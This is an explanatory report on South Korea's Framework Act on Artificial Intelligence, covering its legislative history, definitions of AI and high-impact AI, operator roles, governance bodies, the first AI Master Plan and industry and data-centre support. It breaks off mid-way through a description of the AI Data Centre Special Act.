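# South Korea's Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence: structure and core provisions

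## How the Act came about, how it is built and what it defines

South Korea's Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust (the Act) is the country's general law on AI. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Only the European Union had passed a comprehensive AI law before South Korea did. The Act provides for national AI planning, lets the state support the AI industry, and puts duties on businesses that supply certain kinds of AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Ministry) administers it.

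The Act's short name in Korean translates as "AI Basic Act". The Korean word *gibonbeop* can be translated as either "basic act" or "framework act". *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the statute by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the second. A law of this type sets out principles, plans and public bodies for a whole field of policy and leaves much of the detail to rules that the executive writes later. Yang (양, 2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, describes such laws as outlining the direction of industrial development and regulation.

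The president issues an Enforcement Decree under the Act, which has legal force and sets details such as how much training computation brings a system under the Act's safety duties. The Ministry then publishes technical notices, as well as non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the law. Businesses had seen drafts since September 2025, but the president did not sign the decree until 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026), one day before the Act took effect. The Ministry released its guideline on high-impact AI on 22 January and had revised it by the 29th.

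### From the first plan to the vote

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Sangchul Park, 2026) traces the Act to the government's National AI Strategy of December 2019. The Ministry assigned the drafting to one of its agencies, and lawmakers in the 2020–2024 National Assembly introduced eleven bills. A subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023, but the bill stalled over the Ministry's wish to have the law declare a principle of "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups attacked the principle, the National Human Rights Commission recommended in August 2023 that lawmakers delete it, and the bill lapsed when that Assembly's term ended.

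The next Assembly began again with 19 bills. Five came from the then ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides together, according to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note on the vote by the law firm Shin & Kim. The Assembly's science and ICT committee merged them in November 2024. The disputed principle was dropped during the committee's review, and "high-risk AI" became "high-impact AI", a term that Park traces to a Canadian bill that expired in January 2025. When the merged bill reached the judiciary committee on 17 December, the chair said that it should pass first and that an amendment could deal with anything unfinished. The full Assembly passed it nine days later with what Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, calls overwhelming bipartisan support, during the turmoil over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law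 and his impeachment.

Park argues that the Act combines promotion and regulation because the Ministry wanted speed above all, so it offered support measures to industry and safeguards to civic groups and progressive lawmakers. He adds that a law covering every sector suited a ministry competing with others for authority over AI. Park is a scholar who has also taken part in the policymaking. He advised the Ministry in 2021 against copying the EU and later joined the presidential committee that has asked for amendments. The judiciary chair's remark supports his point about haste, but his claim that the Ministry wanted more authority is his own inference. The Ministry describes the combination as promotion with the minimum necessary regulation.

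Some lawmakers soon had second thoughts. In April 2025 Hwang Jeonga, one of the few former scientists on the science committee, introduced a bill to delay enforcement by three years, but the committee did not support it.

### The chapters and the amending Acts

The Act has six chapters. The table follows the current article list of the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), which publishes English versions of Korean statutes.

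| Chapter | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–5 | Purpose, definitions, principles, scope, relation to other statutes |
| II. Governance | 6–12 | AI Master Plan, National AI Strategy Committee, AI Policy Center, AI Safety Institute |
| III. Technology and industry | 13–26, plus 17-2, 22-2 and 22-3 | Research, standards, training data, small firms, skilled workers, clusters, data centres |
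| IV. Ethics and trustworthiness | 27–36 | Ethics principles, certification, transparency, safety, high-impact AI, domestic representatives |
| V. Supplementary provisions | 37–41 | Funding, statistics, delegation, investigations |
| VI. Penalties | 42–43 | Penalties and administrative fines |

Measured by number of articles, the Act is mostly about promoting AI. Chapter III, which covers promotion, now has 17 articles, while the duties of businesses take up six (Articles 31 to 36).

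Two later Acts have amended the text, No. 21065 of 1 October 2025 and No. 21311, promulgated on 20 January 2026. The Assembly passed the second on 30 December 2025, and MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) reports that it merged nine revision bills. Accounts differ on when this amendment took effect because it did so in two stages, which the Ministry confirmed in an announcement covered in Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. The reorganisation of the presidential committee and the support for specialist staff applied from 22 January 2026, when the Act itself took effect. The Ministry set 21 July 2026 for the remaining measures, such as the promotion of AI in the public sector, because they needed more detailed rules first.

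### What counts as AI, and as high-impact AI

Article 2 defines "artificial intelligence" very broadly, as the use of electronic means to reproduce things the human mind can do, such as learn, reason, perceive, judge and understand language. An "AI system" is an AI-based system with "various levels of autonomy and adaptability" that, for a given objective, infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions that affect real or virtual environments. "Generative AI" is an AI system that produces text, sound, images or other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data.

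The Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on the duties of businesses that supply high-impact AI (*고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*) partly explains the vaguer words in the second definition. An objective may be explicit, such as one written in by a developer, or implicit, such as one formed from training data. Autonomy means a system can learn from data, assess its surroundings and run without direct human intervention. Adaptability, which the guideline treats as a property of systems based on machine learning, means a system can keep changing its behaviour as it receives new data.

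"High-impact AI" is the category that matters most for regulation, and it has two conditions. The system must be liable to affect human life, physical safety or basic rights significantly, or to put them at risk. It must also operate in an area on the statutory list. Park sorts the ten named areas by the kind of harm at stake:

- Physical safety: energy supply; the production of drinking water; medical devices; nuclear materials and facilities; the main operation of transport vehicles, facilities and systems.
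- Rights: the provision and use of health care; biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest; judgments that weigh heavily on a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan reviews; public bodies' decisions that affect the public, such as eligibility for a service; the assessment of pupils from early childhood to secondary school.

An eleventh item lets the government add areas by presidential decree.

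A system must meet both conditions to fall within the category. A power company's program for drafting press releases is used in a listed sector, energy, but it threatens nobody's life or rights. A companion chatbot that encouraged a user to self-harm would be dangerous, but it would fall outside the category until a decree added companionship to the list. The list gives businesses some certainty, but the category can't cover a new danger until the government notices it.

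### Who is who: the case of a hiring tool

The Act places its duties on the "AI business operator", a company, organisation, individual or public body that does business in the AI industry. The two kinds are developers, which develop and provide AI, and service providers (the statute's term translates roughly as "AI-using business operator"), which use AI provided by a developer to offer AI products or services. One firm can be both. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) names Naver and OpenAI as developers and Wrtn, a Korean company that offers an AI writing service, as a possible service provider.

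The Act also defines a "user" as someone who receives an AI product or service, and an "affected person" as someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights are significantly affected by one.

Park applies the Ministry's guidelines to a hypothetical case in which company A builds a tool that screens job applications, B resells it unchanged, C uses it to recruit staff, and D applies to C for a job. Park then compares the result with the EU's AI Act.

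| Party | Role under the Ministry's guidelines | Role under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A, which builds the tool | Developer and service provider | Provider |
| B, which resells it | Service provider | Distributor |
| C, which recruits with it | User | Deployer |
| D, who applies for the job | Affected person | Affected person |

A bank that buys a tool for screening loan applicants would have the same role as C, and the applicant would have the same role as D. If A had built its product on someone else's general-purpose model, A would still count as the developer of the high-impact system, because the guideline treats such integration as a major change of function.

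Whether the tool counts as high-impact AI depends on how much of the decision it makes. Hiring is on the list, but according to Park, the Ministry's guideline on the category covers only fully automated hiring. The tool would probably fall outside the category if a recruiter reads its ranking and then decides. The guideline is slightly broader for loans, where it covers certain reviews that AI significantly influences.

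Surprisingly, C, the company that actually rejects people with the tool, is a "user" and so has none of an operator's duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, written before the guidelines existed, interpreted the two kinds of operator as reflecting a distinction between developers and deployers, which would have made C an operator. Park reads the text the same way. He argues that the definition, which covers a business that provides something "by use of" another's AI, fits an employer better than a reseller. He attributes the Ministry's choice to worry about burdening every industry that uses AI. Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights, interviewed by Kim (김, 2026) in *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, calls the exemption of hospitals and companies that use AI the Act's biggest problem.

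The statute's wording also gives the Ministry's reading some support. The test is whether a business provides an AI product or service, and in ordinary speech an employer does not provide one to the people it turns down. But the Ministry does not apply this reading consistently. In its guideline on operators' duties, it answers a question from a business that merely runs a system it bought by saying that service providers, too, must have a risk plan. Another answer describes how a user who objects to an AI decision might get a human review, which makes sense if the user is a rejected applicant but very little sense if the user is the company that rejected them. Since guidelines do not bind the courts, a judge could still decide that C is a service provider.

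If a bank instead offered the AI loan service in its own app, the customer would arguably be both a user and an affected person, because they would receive the service and be affected by it. The Ministry allows for this overlap in its guidance, which separates users whom the AI directly affects from other users.

### How far the Act reaches

Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so a foreign company can have duties under it even with no office in the country. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this may go further than the EU's law, because an indirect effect on the Korean market seems to be enough, even if nobody has placed an AI system there.

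However, Article 4 mentions users but not affected persons, which leaves a gap. If an employer in California used an American tool to reject applicants living in Seoul, the user would be in California, so the Act would apply only if the rejections counted as an effect on the Korean market.

The Act does not cover AI used only for national defence or security, and a presidential decree identifies these systems. A system that both the army and a civilian hospital use does not qualify for this exemption.

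Under Article 5, the Act applies generally but gives way where another law has a special provision on the same matter. Article 34 avoids some duplication by treating equivalent measures under other laws as compliance with its duties on high-impact AI. The Enforcement Decree applies this to digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships, among others. Other laws also continue to protect people whom the Act protects weakly. The rejected job applicant, for example, can turn to Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which Yang cites as Korea's guarantee of consent and of a right to know when AI handles personal data.

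### Is "AI system" too broad?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, wants the Assembly to rewrite the Act's definition of "AI system". ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that a law promoting an industry can define AI loosely, but a law regulating it has to identify the systems that raise new problems, and the Act uses the same terms for both purposes. ITIF finds the definition too broad, because plenty of traditional software makes predictions or recommendations, and vague, because "AI-based", "autonomy" and "adaptability" have no clear technical meaning. It also expects the definition to need constant amendment, because it could cover both statistical models in old spreadsheets and tools that do not exist yet.

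ITIF's replacement would cover only systems that use machine learning to infer how to reach a set of objectives, "based on parameters unknown to the provider or user". This is meant to limit the law to software whose workings people cannot easily see, on the view that ordinary programs do not pose the novel risks that would justify special regulation.

One argument for the Act's broad definition of an AI system is that it closely resembles the OECD's definition, revised in 2023, and the one in the EU's AI Act. Both of those describe systems that infer outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, that influence physical or virtual environments, and that vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. A company that sells in both South Korea and the EU benefits from applying roughly the same test in each. However, the OECD and the EU refer to a "machine-based" system, while the Korean Act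 refers to an "AI-based" one and so relies on its own very wide definition of AI. A recital in the EU Act also explains that its definition should not cover systems that run solely on rules written by people, and the Korean Act has no such passage. The Ministry's interpretation of adaptability suggests a similar exclusion, but it is only a guideline.

The second defence is that meeting the definition does not by itself create duties. Duties apply only when a system is generative, high-impact, or trained with computation above the decree's threshold, and the Future of Privacy Forum observes that the Act leaves providers of most AI systems unregulated. The statistical model in a spreadsheet that worries ITIF would be regulated only if it were used to make decisions such as whether to grant a loan.

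The disagreement matters in cases like a bank that automatically rejects borrowers using a simple scoring formula fitted to past loans. People who think regulation should follow the effect on people will want the formula covered, because the borrower loses the loan however simple the method is, while those who think AI law should deal only with what is new about AI will leave it to ordinary credit law. The present definition probably covers the formula, if a fixed formula has enough autonomy and adaptability to qualify.

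ITIF's wording would not settle such cases cleanly either. A bank that wrote the formula itself would not be covered, because it knows every number in it, but a bank that bought the identical formula from a vendor that kept the numbers secret might be. The developer of a large neural network can print out every parameter but usually cannot say what the parameters mean, and a test of whether they are "unknown" does not capture that. ITIF's complaint about "AI-based" is fair, but the Assembly could address it by borrowing the EU's exclusion for rules that people wrote, without adopting a test that depends on who has seen the numbers.

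## The master plan and the bodies that carry it out

The Act's loose definition of AI matters less in Chapter II, which covers national policy, because planning does not need a sharp line between AI and other software. Article 6 requires an AI Master Plan every three years. Articles 7 to 12 provide for three bodies. The National AI Strategy Committee decides policy under the president, while the AI Policy Center and the AI Safety Institute do research and give technical support. The committee and the Safety Institute already existed when the Assembly passed the Act, but the government had not set up the Policy Center by July 2026.

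### Who writes the plan and who approves it

Under Article 6, the Minister of Science and ICT drafts the plan after hearing from other central agencies and local governments. The Minister can ask them for documents. The committee reviews and approves the draft, and the Minister puts it into effect. Later changes also need the committee's review and approval, unless they are minor.

According to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), in which the Vietnamese legal website phapluatphattrien.vn summarizes the original text, the plan must set the direction of AI policy and cover specialist training, funding, and the laws and ethics of a society that uses AI. It must also address trust, which includes fairness, transparency, accountability and safety, and set out how the country will respond to changes in education, work, the economy and culture. The Minister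 can add other subjects.

The committee wrote much of the first plan itself. It set the direction at its launch on 8 September 2025, then held more than 100 meetings in three months and had a draft by November. In December it presented the draft to 330 organisations. According to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the committee approved the final version at its second full session in February 2026 and published it jointly with the Ministry as the Korea AI Action Plan, also titled "AI Master Plan (2026–2028)".

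So the committee was largely reviewing its own work, whereas Article 6 has the Ministry draft the plan and the committee review it. The draft was also two months old when Article 6 took effect. The Ministry and the committee were never fully independent, because the Minister sits on the committee, but a Ministry draft would have been reviewed by a body that hadn't written it.

### What the first plan contains

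The plan has three "policy pillars": building an environment for AI innovation, spreading AI throughout the country, and contributing to what it calls a global "AI basic society", in which AI supports welfare, work and education. The pillars contain 12 strategic areas, 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. Each recommendation names one or more ministries and usually gives a date.

Task 8, on who runs data and AI policy inside government, is typical. It opens with the criticism that three separate statutes govern public and private data and four committees oversee policy and settle disputes. The National AI Strategy Committee was to produce an overall scheme by June 2026 that divides the work among chief officers for technology, AI and data. The Ministry and other agencies were to turn this scheme into an implementation plan by September and send the necessary bills to the Assembly by December,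 so a delay by the committee would delay both steps.

The Ministry of Science and ICT has the lead on 121 of the 326 recommendations. The education ministry has 32, the industry ministry 31, the interior ministry 25, the defence ministry 23 and the health and welfare ministry 17. The National Intelligence Service has ten, and the committee assigned itself nine.

Over four-fifths of the three-year plan's recommendations are due in its first year. Ministries had to complete 81 in the first quarter of 2026, although the committee approved the plan only in February. Another 185 are due in the rest of 2026, and 60 in 2027 or later. The timetable is less ambitious than it looks, because many of the early deadlines are for writing further plans. The health ministry, for instance, had until March to work out how AI developers could use its health data platform.

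Article 6 requires the plan to cover trust and safety, but none of the 12 areas has either as its title. Related work appears under other headings. Under computing infrastructure, for example, the National Intelligence Service has until June 2027 to set up a system in which outside experts attack public-sector AI to find weaknesses in its safety and privacy.

The plan has a separate area for defence, even though the Act excludes AI used only for defence. The committee's authority over defence presumably comes more from the president, who chairs it, than from the Act. The plan calls for a chief AI officer for defence and faster purchasing of AI, on the grounds that the technology changes every three to six months while the military can take more than ten years to acquire a weapon. The defence ministry was also to work out with the health ministry, by June 2026, how to pool the medical data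 that the armed forces hold.

### Deadlines and how the plan binds ministries

It is unclear how many of the deadlines the ministries have met. The committee reported on its first year in September 2026, after the deadlines for the first two quarters had passed. According to Park Jong-jin (박, 2026), in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*, the committee listed the plan itself first among its achievements. 이데일리's *국가AI전략위 출범 1년…AI 정책 '실행'으로 전환* (2026) describes the committee as now moving from laying foundations to carrying out policy.

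Under the plan, the Ministry has until the end of 2026 to have a platform running that shows where to find all public and private data useful for AI. In April the government finished a narrower platform, for data that public bodies share with each other. A related pilot has served 848 of these bodies since September, and they had registered 54,768 shared datasets by October. This is progress, but the narrower platform leaves out private data, so it does not meet the target by itself.

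A vacancy in the president's office may have slowed progress. The presidential secretary for AI chairs a council of the officials responsible for AI in each ministry. Park Jong-jin (박, 2026) notes in *국가인공지능'성과'위원회* that the job stayed empty for about three months after Ha Jung-woo left it in 2026. The column's title replaces "strategy" in the committee's name with "results". Ha came back as the committee's full-time vice-chair and promised to prove himself by results. His successor as secretary, Lee Hae-min, took office on 1 September and first chaired the council a month later.

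The plan is ambiguous about how binding it is. It calls its 326 items recommendations but also describes them as things that ministries have to carry out. The Act's fines are for businesses, so a ministry that misses a deadline isn't fined. The committee can still put pressure on ministries by monitoring their progress and by working through the budget. For example, one recommendation would require publicly funded projects to register the AI training data they produce. The Ministry was to propose a law for this by June 2026. Under the plan, the budget ministry is also to put the rule into its spending guidelines by December, whether or not the law has passed, and apply it to all projects from 2027, which would make it hard for agencies that want project funding to ignore.

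### The National AI Strategy Committee

In July 2024, President Yoon's cabinet approved a decree creating a National AI Committee, with the president as chair and about 45 members, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'*. The Act, passed that December, gave the committee a statutory basis.

Lee Jae Myung promised during his presidential campaign to strengthen the committee and lead AI policy himself. As president, he replaced the committee before the Act took effect. His decree of 4 September 2025 ended the terms of the sitting members but kept the old committee's decisions valid, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*. The table is based on a comparison by Shin & Kim.

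| | National AI Committee | National AI Strategy Committee, from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 45 | 50 |
| Vice-chairs | One | Three, including a full-time civilian |
| Ministers | Fewer ministries | Adds defence, health, environment, labour and small business |
| Main powers | Policy, research and investment strategy, infrastructure, regulatory reform | Adds long-term national strategy, coordination between ministries, and checks on progress and results |
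| Council of AI officers | None | Vice-ministers and deputy heads of local governments |

This created a legal problem, because the Act still described the old committee, with at most 45 members and one vice-chair, and a decree cannot override a statute. The January 2026 amendment solved it by writing the reorganisation into the Act from its first day in force, so the two versions never conflicted. The amendment also changed the "sectoral committees" of Article 10 into "expert standing committees", in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation of the new heading. It did not change the disputed rules on businesses and penalties, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (Yoo, 2025).

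By law, the committee's members are ministers, senior officials from the president's office and the National Security Office, and experts whom the president appoints. Some decisions may affect the experts' employers, and Article 9 has rules for excluding members with a conflict of interest. In September 2025 the committee had eight subcommittees, on subjects from data to defence. ITIF reports that each would help review the government's AI budget, which rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion in 2026.

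The committee "deliberates and decides" on a long list of subjects. The original list includes the Master Plan, investment, the regulation of high-impact AI, and finding and improving regulations that hold back the AI industry. The list does not give the committee power to issue regulations or fine companies, and its influence over rules comes from Article 8.

### The Policy Center and the Safety Institute

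Under Article 11, the Minister "may" designate an AI Policy Center to provide expertise for the Master Plan, study how AI affects society and daily life, and forecast what new laws the country will need. Seungmin Lee lists the center among the preparations that remained "unaddressed" in July 2026. Article 11 does not require a center, so the government has not broken the law by waiting, but the first plan went ahead without the body meant to give it technical support.

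The government opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2024, a month before the Assembly voted. Article 12 gives it a legal basis and allows the state to fund it. The institute analyses risks, studies how to evaluate the safety of AI, develops safety technology and standards, and works with similar bodies abroad. These research and support tasks do not include the power to stop a company from releasing a model. ITIF wants the Assembly to strengthen the institute's role by having it test systems already in use in high-impact fields, track failures and publish its findings.

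### Should one committee direct every ministry?

Under Article 8, the committee can send a recommendation or opinion to a public body or an AI business. If the committee recommends that a public body change a law or system, the head of that body must draw up a plan for doing so, but businesses have no such duty.

If the committee told the financial regulator to relax a rule on AI in lending, the regulator would have to write a plan for doing so, but it could propose a narrow or slow change. If the rule were in a statute, only the Assembly could change it.

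One argument for giving a central body this power is that AI policy was scattered. Financial News (2026) describes coordinating it as the core purpose of the committee and the plan. Lee Hae-min told the council of AI officers that walls between ministries slow down good policies, which she said she had seen both in business and in the Assembly, according to Park Jong-jin (박, 2026), in *이해민 AI수석 "부처 간 칸막이 없애야"*. The plan's section on data supports her point, describing around 200 data platforms that are poorly standardised and have no common criteria for connecting them.

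ITIF agrees that a central committee should set the national strategy and steer the budget, because otherwise money would go to unrelated projects. But it wants the Assembly to take away the committee's power over regulation, which it says makes the committee a "de facto master regulator". It argues that the health ministry understands the risks of medical AI and the transport ministry those of self-driving cars, while a general committee knows a little about each. ITIF expects such a committee to write rules that are too rigid for safe products and too weak for dangerous ones. The Assembly has since strengthened the committee instead.

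"Master regulator" overstates what Article 8 requires, since a duty to write a plan is much weaker than a duty to obey. ITIF's amendment would remove that legal duty but leave most of the political pressure, because in practice a minister would find it hard to resist a committee chaired by the president even without Article 8.

ITIF's proposal also depends on telling strategy from regulation, which can be hard, as the first plan shows. The plan proposes letting AI developers train on copyrighted works. Where no market for licences exists, they could use a work first and pay later, unless the owner has opted out. This is central to the strategy for building Korean AI models, but it is also a detailed copyright rule. If ITIF's amendment allowed the committee to ask for more training data but not to suggest changes to copyright law, the culture ministry could weigh authors' interests with fewer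 instructions from above, but it could also block the strategy. People who worry more about delay than about bad rules will want the committee, rather than the ministry, to have the last word.

### The decisions of November 2026

The committee took up legislation directly at its third full session, on 6 November 2026, with Ha presiding. Cho (조, 2026) reports in *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* that Ha wanted all ministries to follow one direction, centred on the Act, when they write or amend laws, so that companies can predict the rules and citizens feel safe.

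The committee justified this by citing the number of bills that mention AI. Kim Dong-won reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (김, 2026) that lawmakers and the government introduced 477 such bills in the roughly 29 months from the opening of the current Assembly to 19 October 2026, or about 16 a month. The previous Assembly had 170 in four years, or between three and four a month. The count includes any bill that mentions AI, whether or not it passed, so it shows the level of interest in AI legislation but not how many of the proposals conflict.

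The committee's main principle is that ministries should amend existing laws, or the decrees under them, before proposing new laws. For businesses, they should prefer clarifying existing rules to adding duties. Defence and national security are an exception because the Act excludes them. The committee wants ministries to consider a separate law first in those areas, and it had already said in September that it would support the early passage of a defence AI law. It also allows separate laws where speed matters to an industry, as with data centres, and quick legislation when misuse of AI threatens people's lives or rights and existing law cannot deal with it.

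A ministry that wants its own law can therefore still argue that its case is urgent. The committee will check whether ministries follow the principles, but it has no authority over members of the Assembly, who can introduce bills themselves. The Assembly had already passed a separate law on AI in public administration, which MLex's *South Korea enacts law to foster public-sector AI development, use* calls the Public AI Act.

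These decisions give some support to both sides. The 477 bills are a good reason to have a coordinator, and no single ministry could coordinate the others. But the committee only told ministries what form their legislation should take and left most of the content to them. It did not write the rules for medicine or finance that ITIF had feared.

The principle does not settle which existing law a ministry should amend, and that could matter more to ITIF than the number of new laws. If hospitals had trouble with an AI system that ranks emergency patients, the government could amend the law on medical devices, which would leave the matter with health officials, or amend the Act to add duties, which the Ministry of Science and ICT would administer. Ha's wish to put the Act at the centre suggests that the second option may become more common. Power would then move from the expert ministries to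 the science ministry, without the committee regulating anything itself.

At the same session the committee set up seven task forces for problems that involve several ministries. Ha directly oversees the three on young people, superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and international cooperation. The others cover cyber resilience, culture and content, training data, and a Korean supply chain for AI from chips to services. All of this is the strategic and practical work that ITIF thinks a central committee should do.

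Some of the targets are easy to check. By March 2027 the cyber task force must have a system for diagnosing AI security and at least three scenarios for failure and recovery in AI data centres. The supply-chain group must deploy new AI services at five or more sites. The superintelligence task force has until June 2027 to find ten additions to the Action Plan that would prepare the country for superintelligence. A list would be enough to meet that target, and it would add ten tasks to the 99 that the plan already gives ministries.

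## Support for industry, research and data centres

Chapter III of the Act gives ministries much of the legal authority they need to carry out the AI Master Plan, but their funding depends on each year's budget. The government had already planned to triple its AI budget for 2026, to 10.1 trillion won by ITIF's figures, before the chapter took effect. The chapter adds rules on what the state may support and which recipients have priority.

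### What the state must do and what it may do

Most of Chapter III lists what the government "may" support, so a company could hardly sue for a grant. The table separates these powers from the firmer duties, based on summaries by phapluatphattrien.vn and ITIF, and includes the January 2026 changes.

| Article | Subject | Duties | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Research and safe use | Publish the results of projects on safe use | Fund research, testing and technology transfer |
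| 14 | Standards | Cooperate with international standards bodies | Issue standards and support private ones |
| 15 | Training data | Run a single system for supplying data | Fund datasets and charge fees |
| 16 | Adoption | Consider AI products first in public purchasing | Pay for advice, training and adoption |
| 17 | Small firms | Give them priority in support | Help them with safety measures and impact assessments |
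| 18 | Start-ups | None | Fund founders, training and commercialisation |
| 21 | Skilled workers | Train and support specialists | Recruit from abroad |
| 23 | Clusters | None | Designate and support them |
| 24 | Test facilities | None | Set them up and open them to companies |
| 25 | Data centres | Promote them | Support their construction, operation and use |
| 26 | Industry association | None | Subsidise its work |

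A few provisions are closer to statements of aim. Article 20, for example, requires the government to "endeavour" to improve laws that affect the industry, and a failure to try would be hard to prove. Article 19 is slightly firmer. It requires active support to help products that combine AI with another industry get temporary licences and enter a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under relaxed rules.

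Article 13 covers ordinary research funding, but it also lists work on safe use, such as emergency stop functions, design standards that protect privacy and methods for assessing AI's effects on society. ITIF objects that the list writes research priorities into a statute and could steer money away from more promising work. It would prefer a research roadmap that the Ministry can update. The objection is weaker because Article 13 allows the government to fund the listed work but does not require it to, and the list ends with a general item for other projects that protect people's rights, safety and property. If research on emergency stops proved useless, the Ministry could stop funding it without an amendment to the Act. The draft Enforcement Decree added criteria for choosing projects, including whether they fit national AI policy, create jobs and are technically feasible.

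ITIF also wants industry, not the government, to write technical standards, because official ones may lag behind practice. Article 14 allows both to write them. Under the article, the government can announce a standard and encourage companies to follow it, but cannot require them to.

Article 15 requires the Minister to build and run an "integrated provision system" that supplies training datasets from one place. The draft decree required the system to have a search function, quality checks and links to other data systems. The private sector must be able to use it freely, which apparently means without restriction rather than without charge, because the Minister may also set fees. Under the draft, the fee would depend on the type of data and its use, and public, non-profit and educational users would be exempt. Digital Today reports that the January 2026 amendment also requires the AI Master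 Plan to cover the standards and scope for releasing public data for AI training.

The Act's provisions on AI clusters mainly give a legal basis to work that had already begun. Article 23 lets national and local governments designate clusters, which are areas where AI companies and institutions gather, and give them financial, administrative and technical support. The Enforcement Decree sets the procedure and the standards for the agencies that run the clusters. A special provision treats certain bodies that already operate with government funding as designated agencies. Asia Business Daily's *"AI Basic Act" Passed by National Assembly* reports that this made an existing AI agency in the south-western city of Gwangju eligible. Gwangju also hoped that the Act would help it attract a national AI computing centre, but cluster status does not entitle a city to one.

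### The support added in January 2026

The amendment's strongest addition is in Article 16, which requires public bodies to give AI products and services "priority consideration" when they buy goods or commission work. A city that needs its meetings transcribed would have to consider AI transcription first, but it could still hire a typist if the software made too many mistakes.

The amendment also exempts officials who buy AI products from compensating their institution for losses the products cause, unless the officials acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This removes one reason for officials to avoid unfamiliar products. The exemption does not settle what the institution might owe a citizen harmed by a product.

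The government approved the detailed rules on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), a week before the duty began. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the May draft. A product qualifies for priority if the Ministry lists it in a notice, or if the association under Article 26, the Korea AI and Software Industry Association, confirms that it uses AI. An industry body can therefore decide which of the industry's products public buyers must consider first. It checks whether a product contains AI, not whether it works well. The Act also defines AI so broadly that much ordinary software could qualify.

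Article 17-2 lets national and local governments pay some or all of the cost of AI services for people who have difficulty using them. Digital Today describes it as help for people whose difficulty is economic, but the draft decree's list was much broader. It included disabled people, everyone aged 65 or over, people on basic welfare benefits, job seekers, women whose careers had been interrupted and employees of small firms outside the capital region. It also included science and engineering workers, who are not the people most likely to be left behind by AI. Being on the list does not entitle anyone to a payment, because Article 17-2 allows governments to pay but does not require it. If the budget were small, who got help would depend more on whom ministries chose from the list than on how broad it was.

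Start-ups gained access to the state's "fund of funds", which invests in companies through venture capital funds. After consulting the small-business minister, the head of any central ministry can ask Korea Venture Investment, the agency responsible for the fund, to draw up a plan for AI investments. The amendment also allows a separate start-up fund in which members of the public can invest.

Two new articles deal with research bodies. Under Article 22-2, universities, companies and others can set up AI research institutes with the Minister's permission. The draft decree set conditions on the institutes' equipment, staff and finances, and provided for research funding, infrastructure and administrative help in return. Article 22-3 is headed "research institutions for securing AI technology" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation (2026).

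### The national superintelligence institute

In the AI Master Plan, the committee and the Ministry of Science and ICT propose a "national superintelligence institute" to develop artificial general intelligence and other advanced AI. No provision of the Act names the institute. The plan's stated reason is that South Korean research of this kind is small and scattered among government institutes, private laboratories and universities. The plan describes the United States, by contrast, as bringing federal datasets and supercomputers together on one platform.

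The Ministry had until June 2026 to draw up a plan for the institute with the budget ministry, and has until the end of December to open it. That work was to cover top researchers, funding, guarantees of independence and new or amended laws. The planners seem to have expected the institute to need a firmer legal basis than a recommendation. Articles 22-2 and 22-3 may provide part of that basis, although the need for the Minister's permission is in tension with independence from the government. It is unclear whether the Ministry has set up the institute.

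### What Article 25 does for data centres

Article 25 directs the government to promote data centres used to develop and run AI. According to Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, this involves administrative and financial support for building and operating them. The government can also help small firms and research institutions use the centres, and it should encourage a balanced spread of centres across the regions.

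Article 25 does not shorten any permit procedure, reserve electricity or exempt a building from other laws. A company that planned a data centre in 2026 could ask for support under the article, but it still needed a building permit and an assessment of the data centre's effect on the power grid. Money could not remove the delays, because they came from laws that other ministries administer.

A bill to promote AI data centres reached the National Assembly on 8 January 2026, two weeks before Article 25 and the rest of the Act took effect, according to the legislative bulletin of the Gyeonggi provincial assembly (경기도의회, 2026). Bizhankook reported that the older Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization left a gap because it had rules only for general data centres, and that complex permits and unstable power supply were holding back private investment.

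### The AI Data Centre Special Act

The Assembly passed the AI Data Centre Special Act on 7 May 2026. The government promulgated it on 9 June, and it takes effect in February 2027. The law combines six bills, four from the ruling party and two from the opposition, according to Shin & Kim. One came from Hwang Jeonga, who had tried to delay the AI Act, and another from Lee Hae-min, who has since become the president's secretary for AI.

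The AI Data Centre Special Act covers facilities under Article 25(1) of the Act that also meet equipment and size standards, which a presidential decree will set. Whether a company gets the new privileges will therefore depend on standards that the Ministry only began drafting in June.

The procedure has three main parts:

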